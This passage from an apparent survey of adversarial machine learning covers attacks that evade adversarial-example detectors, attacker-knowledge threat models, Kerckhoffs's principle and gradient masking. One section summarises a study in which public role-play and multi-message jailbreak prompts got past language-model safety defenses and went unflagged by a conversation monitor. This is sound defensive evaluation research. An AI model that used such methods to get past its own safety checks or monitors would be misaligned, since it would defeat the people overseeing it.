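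For the second attempt they left $U(x)$ out of the loss altogether. The disagreement is small if the network gives the same answer no matter which units are off, so they aimed for that directly. They drew $K$ fixed versions of the network, each with its own random choice of units, and minimized the average of the usual attack loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

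If $K$ is large enough, an image that gets the target label from all $K$ versions will very probably get it from new versions too. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The attacker had the same knowledge in both attempts and changed only the loss function.

The detector forced the attack to make larger changes to the images. The mean distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, although the changes remained invisible.

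In the limited-knowledge test on MNIST, 90% of the examples transferred to a model trained on different data, and 98% transferred when the distance was increased by another 15%, to 4.23. The gap between the limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers is small because even the perfect-knowledge attacker cannot predict which units will be off, and so already needs an image that fools many slightly different networks. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defense of the ten that they had not completely broken, and considered randomization the most promising direction for future work.

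### Results for all ten detectors

The other five detectors came from four research groups. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis (PCA), which represents each image as a combination of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across natural images to those that vary least. On MNIST, the last patterns contributed far more to adversarial examples than to natural digits.

Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the images. MNIST digits are surrounded by a border that is nearly always black, and the attacks brightened it slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no difference between natural and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, a perfect-knowledge attacker could avoid detection by leaving the last patterns unchanged.

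Bhagoji and colleagues trained a classifier on only the first few principal components of the images, so that changes to the rest would have no effect. The version that used 25 components was nearly three times as hard to attack as the same network with all 784. However, both were fully connected networks, a design rarely used for images, and almost any standard convolutional network without a defense was harder to attack than either. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same idea to a convolutional network, it added no robustness.

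Li and Li proposed two detectors. One applies PCA to the classifier's inner layers, and the other blurs the image before classifying it. Besides their eleventh class, Grosse and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares a batch of suspect images with a batch of natural ones.

| Detector | Zero-knowledge attacker | Perfect-knowledge attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | MNIST: caught 98.5% | Always evaded; distance 2.05 to 2.26 |
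| Gong, second network | MNIST: caught 98% | Always evaded; distance 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Metzen, inner layers | CIFAR-10: caught 81%, flagged 28% of natural images | Evaded; distance 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Hendrycks, PCA of pixels | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded |
| Bhagoji, fewer patterns | – | Easier to attack than almost any undefended convolutional network |
| Li, PCA of inner layers | MNIST: flagged 92% of natural images | – |
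| Grosse, batch test | Missed batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Feinman, density | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST; distance 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Feinman, dropout | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% evaded; MNIST distance 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Li, blurring | MNIST: stopped 80% of low-confidence examples | Evaded; no increase in distance |

Six of the ten defenses were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. Against perfect-knowledge attackers, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could evade all ten with adversarial examples whose changes were invisible.

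They rebuilt seven of the detectors because they could not get the original code, even after contacting the designers. The reconstruction could therefore explain some of the weaker zero-knowledge results. Metzen and colleagues' detector, for example, was very sensitive to how it was trained. But the perfect-knowledge results are hard to explain this way, because the rebuilt versions of Grosse's and Gong's detectors caught nearly everything in the zero-knowledge test and stopped nothing once the attack took them into account.

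### A second meaning of "zero knowledge"

Biggio and Roli, who both co-authored the 2013 paper that Carlini and Wagner credit, also describe zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge attackers in *Wild Patterns*, but define them differently. They list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm (including the objective it minimizes in training), and the trained parameters.

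A perfect-knowledge attacker knows all four. The limited-knowledge attacker is essentially the one from 2013, but Biggio and Roli add a variant that also does not know the algorithm and has to choose a different one for the surrogate.

Their zero-knowledge attacker has no exact knowledge of any of the four, but can send inputs to the system and see the resulting labels or confidence scores. They equate this with a black-box attack but doubt that "zero" is the right word, because an attacker who knows that a network tells animals apart also knows that its designers trained it on pictures of animals. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes could matter. For example, adding code that never runs will not help a malicious program evade a detector that monitors running programs.

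The two zero-knowledge attackers have almost opposite advantages. Carlini and Wagner's attacker knows the classifier's parameters but is unaware of the detector and gets no feedback from it. Biggio and Roli's attacker doesn't know the parameters but can observe how the deployed system responds, including any built-in defense. If the system starts rejecting images, this attacker will notice and can search for images that the system accepts, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer did by sending test messages. A defense could therefore easily pass one kind of zero-knowledge test and fail the other.

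NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes attacker knowledge in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, alongside goals, objectives and capabilities. In a presentation on the subject, NIST's Apostol Vassilev labels the levels of knowledge white-box, gray-box and black-box. CADE's short summary, *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system and black-box attackers as having only limited access to it. An attacker with limited access may or may not know that a defense is in place, so an evaluator who uses the term "black-box" still has to specify whether the attacker knows.

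### When an unaware attacker is enough

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) studies jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. The paper's attacker can only send prompts to the model and does not know which defense the model has.

Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The designers of most of these defenses had built and evaluated them against machine-generated attacks, which often add a strange-looking string of characters to the end of a prompt. Pratap and colleagues instead collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and GitHub. These prompts are written in ordinary language and set up a role-play, describe a hypothetical situation, or spread a harmful request over several messages. Nobody had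 tuned the prompts to get past these defenses.

For each defense, they identified an assumption it relies on and, before looking at the data, predicted what the results should look like if the assumption were false. One of the defenses, Erase-and-Check, deletes more and more of the end of a prompt and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker has added a limited amount of text to the end of a recognizably harmful request. If the harmful meaning is instead spread throughout the prompt, deleting more text should not change how often the attack succeeds.

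Pratap and colleagues defend their choice of attacker by arguing that if a defense's assumptions fail against off-the-shelf prompts, there is no basis for claiming that it withstands adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner use the same reasoning to stop testing a defense after a zero-knowledge attack succeeds.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that the assumptions mostly do not hold for prompts of this kind and that the defenses fail in predictable ways. For example, a monitor meant to halt harmful conversations raised no alarm in 87.9% of successful multi-message jailbreaks. The monitor's designers had not specified exactly when it should halt a conversation, so this figure applies to the rule that Pratap and colleagues supplied. A more knowledgeable attacker could only have made the result worse for that version of the monitor.

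The same test could not have shown that a defense works. Four of the six models refused all 100 single-message prompts without a defense, so their refusals with one in place are not evidence that it works. If a defense had blocked every prompt that succeeded against the other two models, that result would have been useful to an operator worried about people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it would not have shown what happens when someone writes a prompt with that defense in mind.

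## Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for assuming full knowledge

A defense can stop one kind of attacker and fail against another, so its designer has to choose which attacker to plan for. Researchers who test defenses usually assume the attacker knows everything about the system except, at most, a small secret. This assumption comes from military cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs's principle.

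### A cipher that the enemy may capture

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders would share for an indefinite period. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third was that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

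Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean keeping the physical parts of the system hidden, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. The key could stay secret. Many people have to carry the physical parts, so the enemy might capture those parts in any engagement. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help retake two towns. He did not apply the rule to a few people exchanging letters for a short time, who can change their method as they please.

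Some of his contemporaries thought these demands excessive. They argued that wartime orders no longer matter after three or four hours, so a cipher only has to stay unbroken that long, and that the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him. An enemy who has broken one message can also immediately read every other message in the same key. He thought an army must be able to change keys, but that it was a mistake to count on doing so in time during a long campaign.

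In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon turned the principle into a mathematical assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations, one for each key. The enemy knows the family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. A system with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because the enemy has the same information as the intended reader.

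Shannon expected readers to object that a codebreaker often doesn't know which system the sender used. One of his two answers was to treat that uncertainty as part of the key. Suppose the enemy knows only that the sender used one of three types of cipher. The enemy then faces a single larger system whose key begins with the choice of type. That choice adds less than 2 bits to the key, whereas the key of a simple substitution cipher is one of $26!$ arrangements of the alphabet, or about 88 bits. If the three types are about equally hard to break, hiding the type at most triples the enemy's work.

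He also answered that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the enemy will probably discover the system eventually.

### How the principle reached machine learning

Barreno and colleagues were already assuming in 2006 that attackers know the learning algorithm. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave Kerckhoffs's principle as the reason for that assumption. They studied a simple detector of unusual network traffic, which computes the average of its training data and flags anything too far from it:

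$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } \|x - c\| > \theta$$

The principle gives the attacker this formula, but not the value of $c$, which the detector learned from its data. Kloft and Laskov argued separately that an attacker who listens to traffic on the same application sees roughly the same harmless data as the detector, and can compute nearly the same average. They therefore assumed that the attacker knows the trained model exactly at all times. This second argument would not work for a model trained on, say, a hospital's private scans.

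Huang and colleagues cited the principle a year later but cautioned that assuming an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) reaches a similar position from the principle of open design, which Saltzer and Schroeder proposed for computer systems in 1975. It argues that keeping a design secret adds little security. Carlini and colleagues went further in 2019, writing that a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the defense algorithm secret even in a black-box threat model. Their black-box attacker may lack the model's parameters but still knows which defense the model uses.

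### The argument step by step

The case for assuming full knowledge has four steps:

1. Attackers can find out or infer how a defense works.
2. A defender cannot set a reliable limit on what they will learn.
3. Security should therefore rest on a small secret that the defender can replace.
4. A test of the defense should give the attacker everything except that secret.

Step 1 is trivially true for a published defense, because the attacker can read the paper. The evidence is weaker for an unpublished one. In the PDF experiment by Biggio and colleagues, attackers with a surrogate model did almost as well as attackers with the real one, but they already knew the features and the type of classifier. The result shows that attackers may not need the trained parameters, but not that they could discover an undisclosed defense.

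Shannon's first answer covers part of this gap. If a company is likely to be using one of ten known defenses, an attacker can prepare for all ten. The attacker cannot prepare this way for an entirely new design, and Shannon's only answer there is his second, that the enemy will eventually learn of it.

Step 2 is about the defender's ignorance. A defender rarely sees what attackers have read, stolen or worked out from the system's responses. The defender therefore can't guarantee that the design will stay secret, but can still estimate how likely that is. Someone who needs a filter to last a week might reasonably bet that nobody will learn how it works in that time.

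For step 3, Carlini and colleagues set two conditions on any secret. The defender must be able to generate a new one efficiently if the old one leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about the secret by querying the system. Their example is a defense that adds one fixed random vector to every output of the network. Suppose an attacker with a copy of the network calculates that its scores for an image should be 2.0 and 5.0, and the deployed system returns 2.7 and 4.6. Subtracting gives the attacker the secret vector, (0.7, −0.4), after a single query.

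Another argument for assuming full knowledge doesn't depend on anything leaking. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers may want to know how a model behaves in the worst case even if no one will attack it. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and a 50% chance would take almost 700 million tests. An evaluator with full knowledge can search for the failure directly, which is more efficient whether or not a real attacker could obtain that knowledge.

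### What could serve as a classifier's key

A cipher needs a secret key, because without one the enemy could read the message as easily as the recipient. A classifier only needs to give the right answer, so it can in principle be robust with nothing hidden. The network that Mądry and colleagues defended with adversarial training kept 45.8% accuracy against an attacker who knew all its parameters. Such a defense has no key, so assuming that the attacker knows everything except the key means assuming full knowledge.

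A designer who does want a key has four main candidates.

| Possible key | How an attacker can get it or manage without it | What replacing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Copy them from a distributed product, or train a surrogate | Retraining, after which old adversarial examples may still work |
| Training data | Collect similar data from the same source | New data, which may closely resemble the old |
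| A fixed key built into the model | Steal it, or infer it from the system's answers | Often retraining |
| Random choices made for each input | Find an input that works for most of the possible choices | Almost nothing |

The weights are the obvious counterpart to a cipher's key, since they are numerous and usually confidential. But changing a cipher's key makes an enemy's knowledge of the old key useless, while knowledge of a classifier's old weights often remains useful after retraining, because adversarial examples transfer between models. A seven-step attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defended network by 37 points when the attacker had its weights, and by 23 points when the attacker had only a separately trained copy. Hiding the weights therefore helped, but a cipher would be considered broken if its messages remained mostly readable after a change of key.

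Training data makes an even worse key, because an attacker can use substitute data from the same distribution, as *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out. The defender usually cannot change that distribution. For example, a spam filter has to learn from the spam that people receive.

Random choices made for each input are the part of a defense most like a cryptographic key. Athalye and colleagues treat them as a legitimate secret, so their white-box attacker knows the network, the defense and the probabilities of the random choices, but not the choices themselves. If the system makes a fresh choice each time, past choices reveal nothing about the next one, so both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions hold.

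This still protects a classifier much less than it would protect a cipher. Decrypting a message with the wrong key normally produces nonsense, but a randomized classifier has to label ordinary images correctly under nearly every random choice. Its different versions therefore behave alike, and an attacker can look for a change that fools most of them. Athalye and colleagues broke several randomized defenses this way. An attacker who can resubmit an image doesn't even need to fool most versions. If the image fools the system on one try in ten, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success.

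### Defenses with a deliberate key

Some researchers have tried to make classifiers more like ciphers by adding a key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defense with a secret component and cites Kerckhoffs's second requirement. The paper's attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can see the classifier's output for any input, but cannot access the secret component.

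*Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) describes a similar setup, in which training and testing use the same secret key. Its main argument for keys is that an attacker can account for any keyless defense when designing the attack.

*The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that monitors values inside the network. A key determines which values it monitors and how it transforms them. A vendor could sell one version to the mass market and another, with a different key, to industrial customers. According to the paper, adversarial examples made for the first version should fail on the second. This would need testing, since adversarial examples often transfer between ordinary networks that share no parameters.

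*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defense that uses a secret key to alter each image just before it enters the model. The algorithm is public, and the defender can replace the key by retraining the model. Retraining is slow and expensive compared with changing the key in the military ciphers Kerckhoffs wrote about in 1883, where a soldier only had to memorize a new word.

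The paper also assumes that the attacker may guess the key and observe the model, but never sees the model's output under the correct key. This could be true where only trusted users get answers. In a service open to the public, anyone can submit an image and see the label, so the assumption leaves out the attacker that Carlini and colleagues' second condition is about.

### The least an attacker should know

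Since papers use terms such as "black-box" and "gray-box" in conflicting ways, Athalye and colleagues suggest listing what the attacker knows instead. Their list covers:

- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- for a randomized defense, the random values themselves or only their distribution
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can query the model, and whether it returns full scores or only the top label

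A defender may keep some of these secret, but Athalye and colleagues say that any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model.

This minimum is less than full knowledge, since a defender can meet it while hiding the weights, the training data and the random values. The limited-knowledge attacker in Carlini and Wagner's detector tests would meet the minimum if allowed to send queries, and also knows how the defender trained the system. Their zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector, would not meet it. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that there is no justification for studying the zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner had used it only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker, and they now discourage others from citing their paper to justify its use.

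Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, such as capping an attack at fewer than several thousand steps. They consider a defense that takes ten seconds to break no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Do real attackers know this much?

Apruzzese and colleagues make the best-known objection in their 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. They argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics.

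Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began in 2005 to put their messages inside attached images, where text filters could not read them. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then covered the images with random noise, which they could do without knowing any filter's parameters. In 2026, Pratap and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts copied from public websites could get past defenses that the prompts' writers had not been targeting.

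This is not a reason to test with less knowledgeable attackers, because a full-knowledge attacker can also use simple tricks if the threat model allows them. The spammers' trick was outside the threat model of most early research. An evaluator could have given the attacker every parameter of a text filter, but if the attacker was allowed to change only the words, the test would not have covered images.

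A full-knowledge test finds the worst case only among the changes it permits, and real attackers may not be limited to those changes, even if they know less than the attacker in the test. Gilmer and colleagues made a related criticism in 2018, which Carlini and colleagues cite when they acknowledge that small pixel changes do not match real threats very well.

Biggio and Roli raise a similar doubt about defenses based on game theory, which assume that each side knows everything about the other. A real attacker's aims may differ from those in the equations. They suggest observing actual attacks and using them to correct the model of the attacker.

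### How much secrecy is worth

Others defend secrecy because it makes attacks take more work. Lowd and Meek's spammer, for example, typically had to send ten thousand test messages or more. Biggio and Roli list hiding information and detecting suspicious queries as possible defenses, under the heading "security by obscurity". Athalye and colleagues note that one defense they broke, which rebuilds images from pieces of clean ones, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't fully know how it rebuilds them.

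Whether the extra work for attackers is enough protection depends on how long the secret has to last. Kerckhoffs's reply to the officers who wanted only three or four hours of protection applies here too. One attacker can find a working adversarial example and share it with everyone, and it may still work after the defender retrains the model. Secrecy can be adequate for a system that changes every day, but attackers have much more time to defeat a detector that stays in use for years.

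Secrecy also keeps out people who might find flaws before an attacker does. Kerckhoffs complained that French experts were recommending wartime ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. An officer at the war ministry had deciphered an official dispatch without the key within a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach the cipher openly, along with codebreaking, so that officers would stop making the mistakes that gave keys away.

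Assuming a weaker attacker is easiest to justify when a company runs the model on its own servers. Customers send inputs and receive answers but never see the weights, and the company can limit the number of queries. Athalye and colleagues' minimum allows claims about this situation. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect that testing a spam detector against attackers who cannot access the model would look very different from worst-case testing of a self-driving car's vision system.

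The usual argument against relying on hidden weights is that attackers can train a surrogate, but the results so far are mixed. When Carlini and Wagner tested an extra-class detector, attackers without its parameters succeeded almost as often as attackers who had them, but needed more than twice the distortion. Query limits would help less if one person could open many accounts. A company could reasonably expect some benefit from hiding its weights, but it would have to measure it for its own system.

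Another argument for assuming full knowledge is that one full-knowledge test covers every weaker attacker within the same threat model, so testers don't have to guess what a particular attacker knows. This holds only if the attack uses that knowledge well, and Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector did not.

### Testing a claim and predicting attacks

Arguments about full knowledge often conflate the conclusion that a perfect-knowledge attack is the right test of a general claim that a model is robust with the conclusion that such an attack is a good prediction of what will happen to the model in use. Shannon supported both in one sentence, calling the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run. The first reason justifies the assumption as a test, while the second is a prediction about enemies and depends on how long the system stays in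 use.

There is a strong case for testing a defense against an attacker with full knowledge of it. A claim of robustness without further conditions covers every attacker within the perturbation budget, so a single successful attack disproves it, no matter how the evaluator learned what the attack required. A defender who wants to rely on a secret can instead claim robustness only against attackers who don't know it. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defense's stated threat model may be useful research but does not break the defense.

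Accuracy under attack is weak evidence of how often a network would fail in use. The network defended by Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 45.8% under attack, but it would not necessarily mislabel more than half of the images it received in use, because most would come from people who were not attacking it. Its failure rate would depend on how many people had a reason to attack it, what they could change and how much effort they would spend. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, although researchers often use that example.

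An operator who wants to forecast attacks needs records of actual attacks on similar systems. Those records would not show whether the model is robust, since a system may have escaped attack only because nobody has yet had a reason to try.

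## Gradient masking: when an attack fails but the model is still vulnerable

Most attacks search for adversarial examples by following the gradient, so they can miss examples that exist even when the attacker knows everything about the classifier. A model has gradient masking when its gradient does not help find these examples. Biggio and colleagues encountered this in 2013, three years before it was named, when flat regions in their neural networks' scores stopped an attacker who knew every parameter.

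### Where the term comes from

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, attacked image classifiers that companies host online. The main text of the February 2016 version has no section on defenses, but a later version, retitled *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, adds one. It puts defenses that build a model without useful gradients in "a category we call *gradient masking*." Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. A slight change to one pixel usually doesn't change which example is most similar, so the gradient is zero.

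Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues also use the term in their November 2016 survey, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, but credit it to the black-box paper. They explain that the name comes from defenders who train models to minimize gradients, so that small changes to the input barely affect the output. This is narrower than the black-box paper's definition, which also covers nearest-neighbor classifiers, even though building one doesn't involve minimizing gradients.

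Later researchers mostly kept the broader meaning. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, uses the term for gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this. Serban and colleagues give the example of binarized networks, which store values with very low precision. These networks show stronger gradient masking than ordinary ones, even if nobody meant them as a defense, and can therefore look more robust than they are.

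The black-box paper also argues that masking is a poor defense, because an attacker can find adversarial examples without the target's gradients. Its attack works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of images, such as 100 handwritten digits, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a surrogate model on those labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by shifting its pixels in the direction that the surrogate's output is most sensitive to, and ask the target to label the new images too.
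4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then attack the surrogate and send the resulting images to the target.

Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries and perturbations of up to 0.3 on MNIST to make a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the altered images, and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. They also trained neural-network surrogates for models that have no useful gradients. After nine rounds, the surrogate's predictions matched those of a nearest-neighbor classifier on 82% of test images, but those of a decision tree on only 63%. They suggest that the tree was harder to copy because its output changes in jumps.

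### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of gradient masking is a defense from the same research group. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique that other researchers had developed for compressing large networks into small ones. It uses a version of softmax that divides every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature:

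$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and a logit gap of 10, the less likely class has a probability of about 0.00005 at $T=1$ and 0.475 at $T=100$. The defender proceeds in four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100, with ordinary labels.
2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities.
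3. Train a second network at the same temperature to reproduce those probabilities.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. It also increased the average number of input features the attacker had to change by about 800% on one network. They attributed the improvement to a $10^{30}$-fold reduction in the gradients that the attack used.

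Most of that fall comes from the last step of the procedure, when the defender sets the temperature back to 1. To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, a network has to produce logit gaps about 100 times as large as usual. At a temperature of 1, those large gaps remain, but softmax no longer divides them by 100.

Consider a network with two classes in which the correct class leads by $10 - 20d$, where $d$ is how far the attacker has moved the input. The label changes at $d = 0.5$. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient is

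$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{wrong}} \cdot \nabla_x\left(Z_{\text{wrong}} - Z_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the wrong class. At the original input, this gives $0.000045 \times 20$, or about 0.0009. That is small, but the fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so both would still move in the right direction.

Multiplying both logits by 100 turns the lead into $1{,}000 - 2{,}000d$. The label still changes at $d = 0.5$, but the probability of the wrong class is now about $10^{-434}$. 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores it as zero.

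| Calculation at the original input | Logit gap | Wrong-class probability | Gradient | Label changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logits | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0009 | $d=0.5$ |
| Logits multiplied by 100 | 1,000 | Rounds to 0 | 0 | $d=0.5$ |
| Multiplied by 100, then divided by 100 before softmax | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0009 | $d=0.5$ |

A gradient of exactly zero has no sign, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. The computed probability stays at zero until the gap falls to roughly 100, at about $d=0.45$. The attacker would have to cover 90% of the distance to the boundary without a usable gradient.

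Carlini and Wagner broke the defense in 2016. In a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they first modified an attack that Papernot's group had designed. They then developed the attack that minimizes differences between logits and published it at a conference in 2017. In the example above, the slope of the logit gap is 2,000 even where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero, so this attack can still find which way to change the image. It succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

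A distilled network has larger logits than an ordinary one, and because the defender trains it separately, its boundary may also shift. Carlini and Wagner's results show that any such shift did little to stop an attacker with a suitable loss function. The original 0.5% measured only one attack's performance, and the reported drop in the gradients was reason to suspect that numerical problems had made that attack fail.

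Papernot and colleagues also defeated distillation with their own black-box attack, since a surrogate trained normally still has usable gradients. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), they later published an extended version of the defense that addressed the numerical problems.

Papernot and colleagues' survey describes a similar result for label smoothing, which trains a network on softened labels instead of labels that assign 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. Label smoothing made networks more robust to the fast gradient sign method, but not to a slower, more precise iterative attack.

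### Networks with saturated units

Large logits affect only the last step of the calculation, but the same problem can occur inside a network. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks whose units operate mostly in the flat parts of their response curves, an idea they took from nerve cells. They reported state-of-the-art results against gradient-based attacks on MNIST without training on adversarial examples. The networks also resisted iterative attacks that targeted a chosen label, including some that use second derivatives.

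A sigmoid unit, the kind used in Biggio and colleagues' networks, shows why a computed gradient of zero is hard to interpret. If the unit has input $h$ and output $g$, its slope is $g(1-g)$. At $h=20$, the true slope is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, but in 32-bit arithmetic $g$ rounds to exactly 1, so a program that calculates $1-g$ gets zero. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path through the network, so a single zero removes that path's contribution to the gradient.

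Brendel and Bethge replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017). They found that the attacks on these saturated networks had failed because of numerical limits in computing the gradients. After they stabilized the computation, the attacks succeeded. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the networks' robustness to be more than a numerical effect, which leaves open whether other saturated networks could be robust.

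The mathematical gradient of a saturated network can point in a useful direction even when the computed gradient is zero, so an attacker may only need to calculate it more carefully. This is a different problem from a poor choice of loss function.

### Training against one-step attacks

Training can also make a network's gradients mislead an attack, even without rounding errors. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step toward the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. They tested it with that attack and with an iterative version that took 20 smaller steps. The results below are for a budget of 16 levels out of 255.

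| Attack | Accuracy of the undefended network | Accuracy of the defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The defended network lost less than four points of accuracy under the one-step attack and nearly all of its accuracy under the iterative one. The defense helped somewhat at smaller budgets. With a budget of 2, the defended network kept 29.1% accuracy under the iterative attack, compared with 23.3% for the undefended one. But under a different iterative attack, which moves away from the correct label instead of toward a chosen one, the defended network was slightly less accurate than the undefended one at the largest budget (23.2% against 25.9%).

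These results alone don't prove gradient masking, because a 20-step attack is more effective than a one-step attack against almost any network. A comparison by Papernot and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They trained MNIST networks on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, then attacked each network using its own gradients and, separately, using a surrogate's.

| Budget in training | Budget in the attack | Success with the network's own gradients | Success with a surrogate's gradients |
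|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the top row, the attacker who used the surrogate succeeded almost four times as often as the one who used the real network. Adversarial examples existed within the budget, but following the network's own gradient often failed to find them.

Papernot and colleagues concluded that training with a budget of 0.15 merely masks the gradients, while training with 0.3 stops their black-box attack. The 1.31% only weakly supports the second claim because it comes from attacks that take one large step. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network also looked strong until they used an iterative attack.

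Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this happens. Training on one-step examples adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L\big(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

The parameters appear twice in this expression because they determine both the network's output and the direction of the attack. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by making the network correct everywhere within the budget or by changing the shape of the loss surface near each training image, so that following the gradient there leads to a harmless point. The training objective does not penalize the second solution, even though it leaves other adversarial examples in place.

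Tramèr and colleagues therefore added a small random step before the gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y))$$

Here $r$ is random noise. With $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 8$, for example, the attacker moves each value up or down by 8 levels at random, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses it to choose the direction of the remaining 8-level move. This helps because the training distorts the gradient most at the original images, and the random step moves the attacker away from them.

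On a perfectly linear model, adding the random step would make the attack about half as strong. The gradient is the same everywhere, so the step uses half the budget and gains nothing on average. If the step makes an attack more successful, the gradient at the original image must have been misleading.

Their proposed defense makes some of the adversarial training examples with other networks, whose parameters stay fixed, so the network being trained can't influence those examples. This improved robustness to attacks from surrogates. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that the one-step attack with a random start could still get past the defense. Mądry and colleagues instead addressed the problem by training on PGD examples.

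Kurakin and colleagues also found a related fault, which they called label leaking, that is easy to confuse with gradient masking. When they trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method, its accuracy was 76.6% on ordinary images and 87.0% on attacked ones. The method uses the correct label to calculate each perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to identify the label from the perturbation. A proper worst-case test could never give a higher accuracy than the ordinary one, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or a one-step attack that did not use the correct label.

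### A failure of measurement

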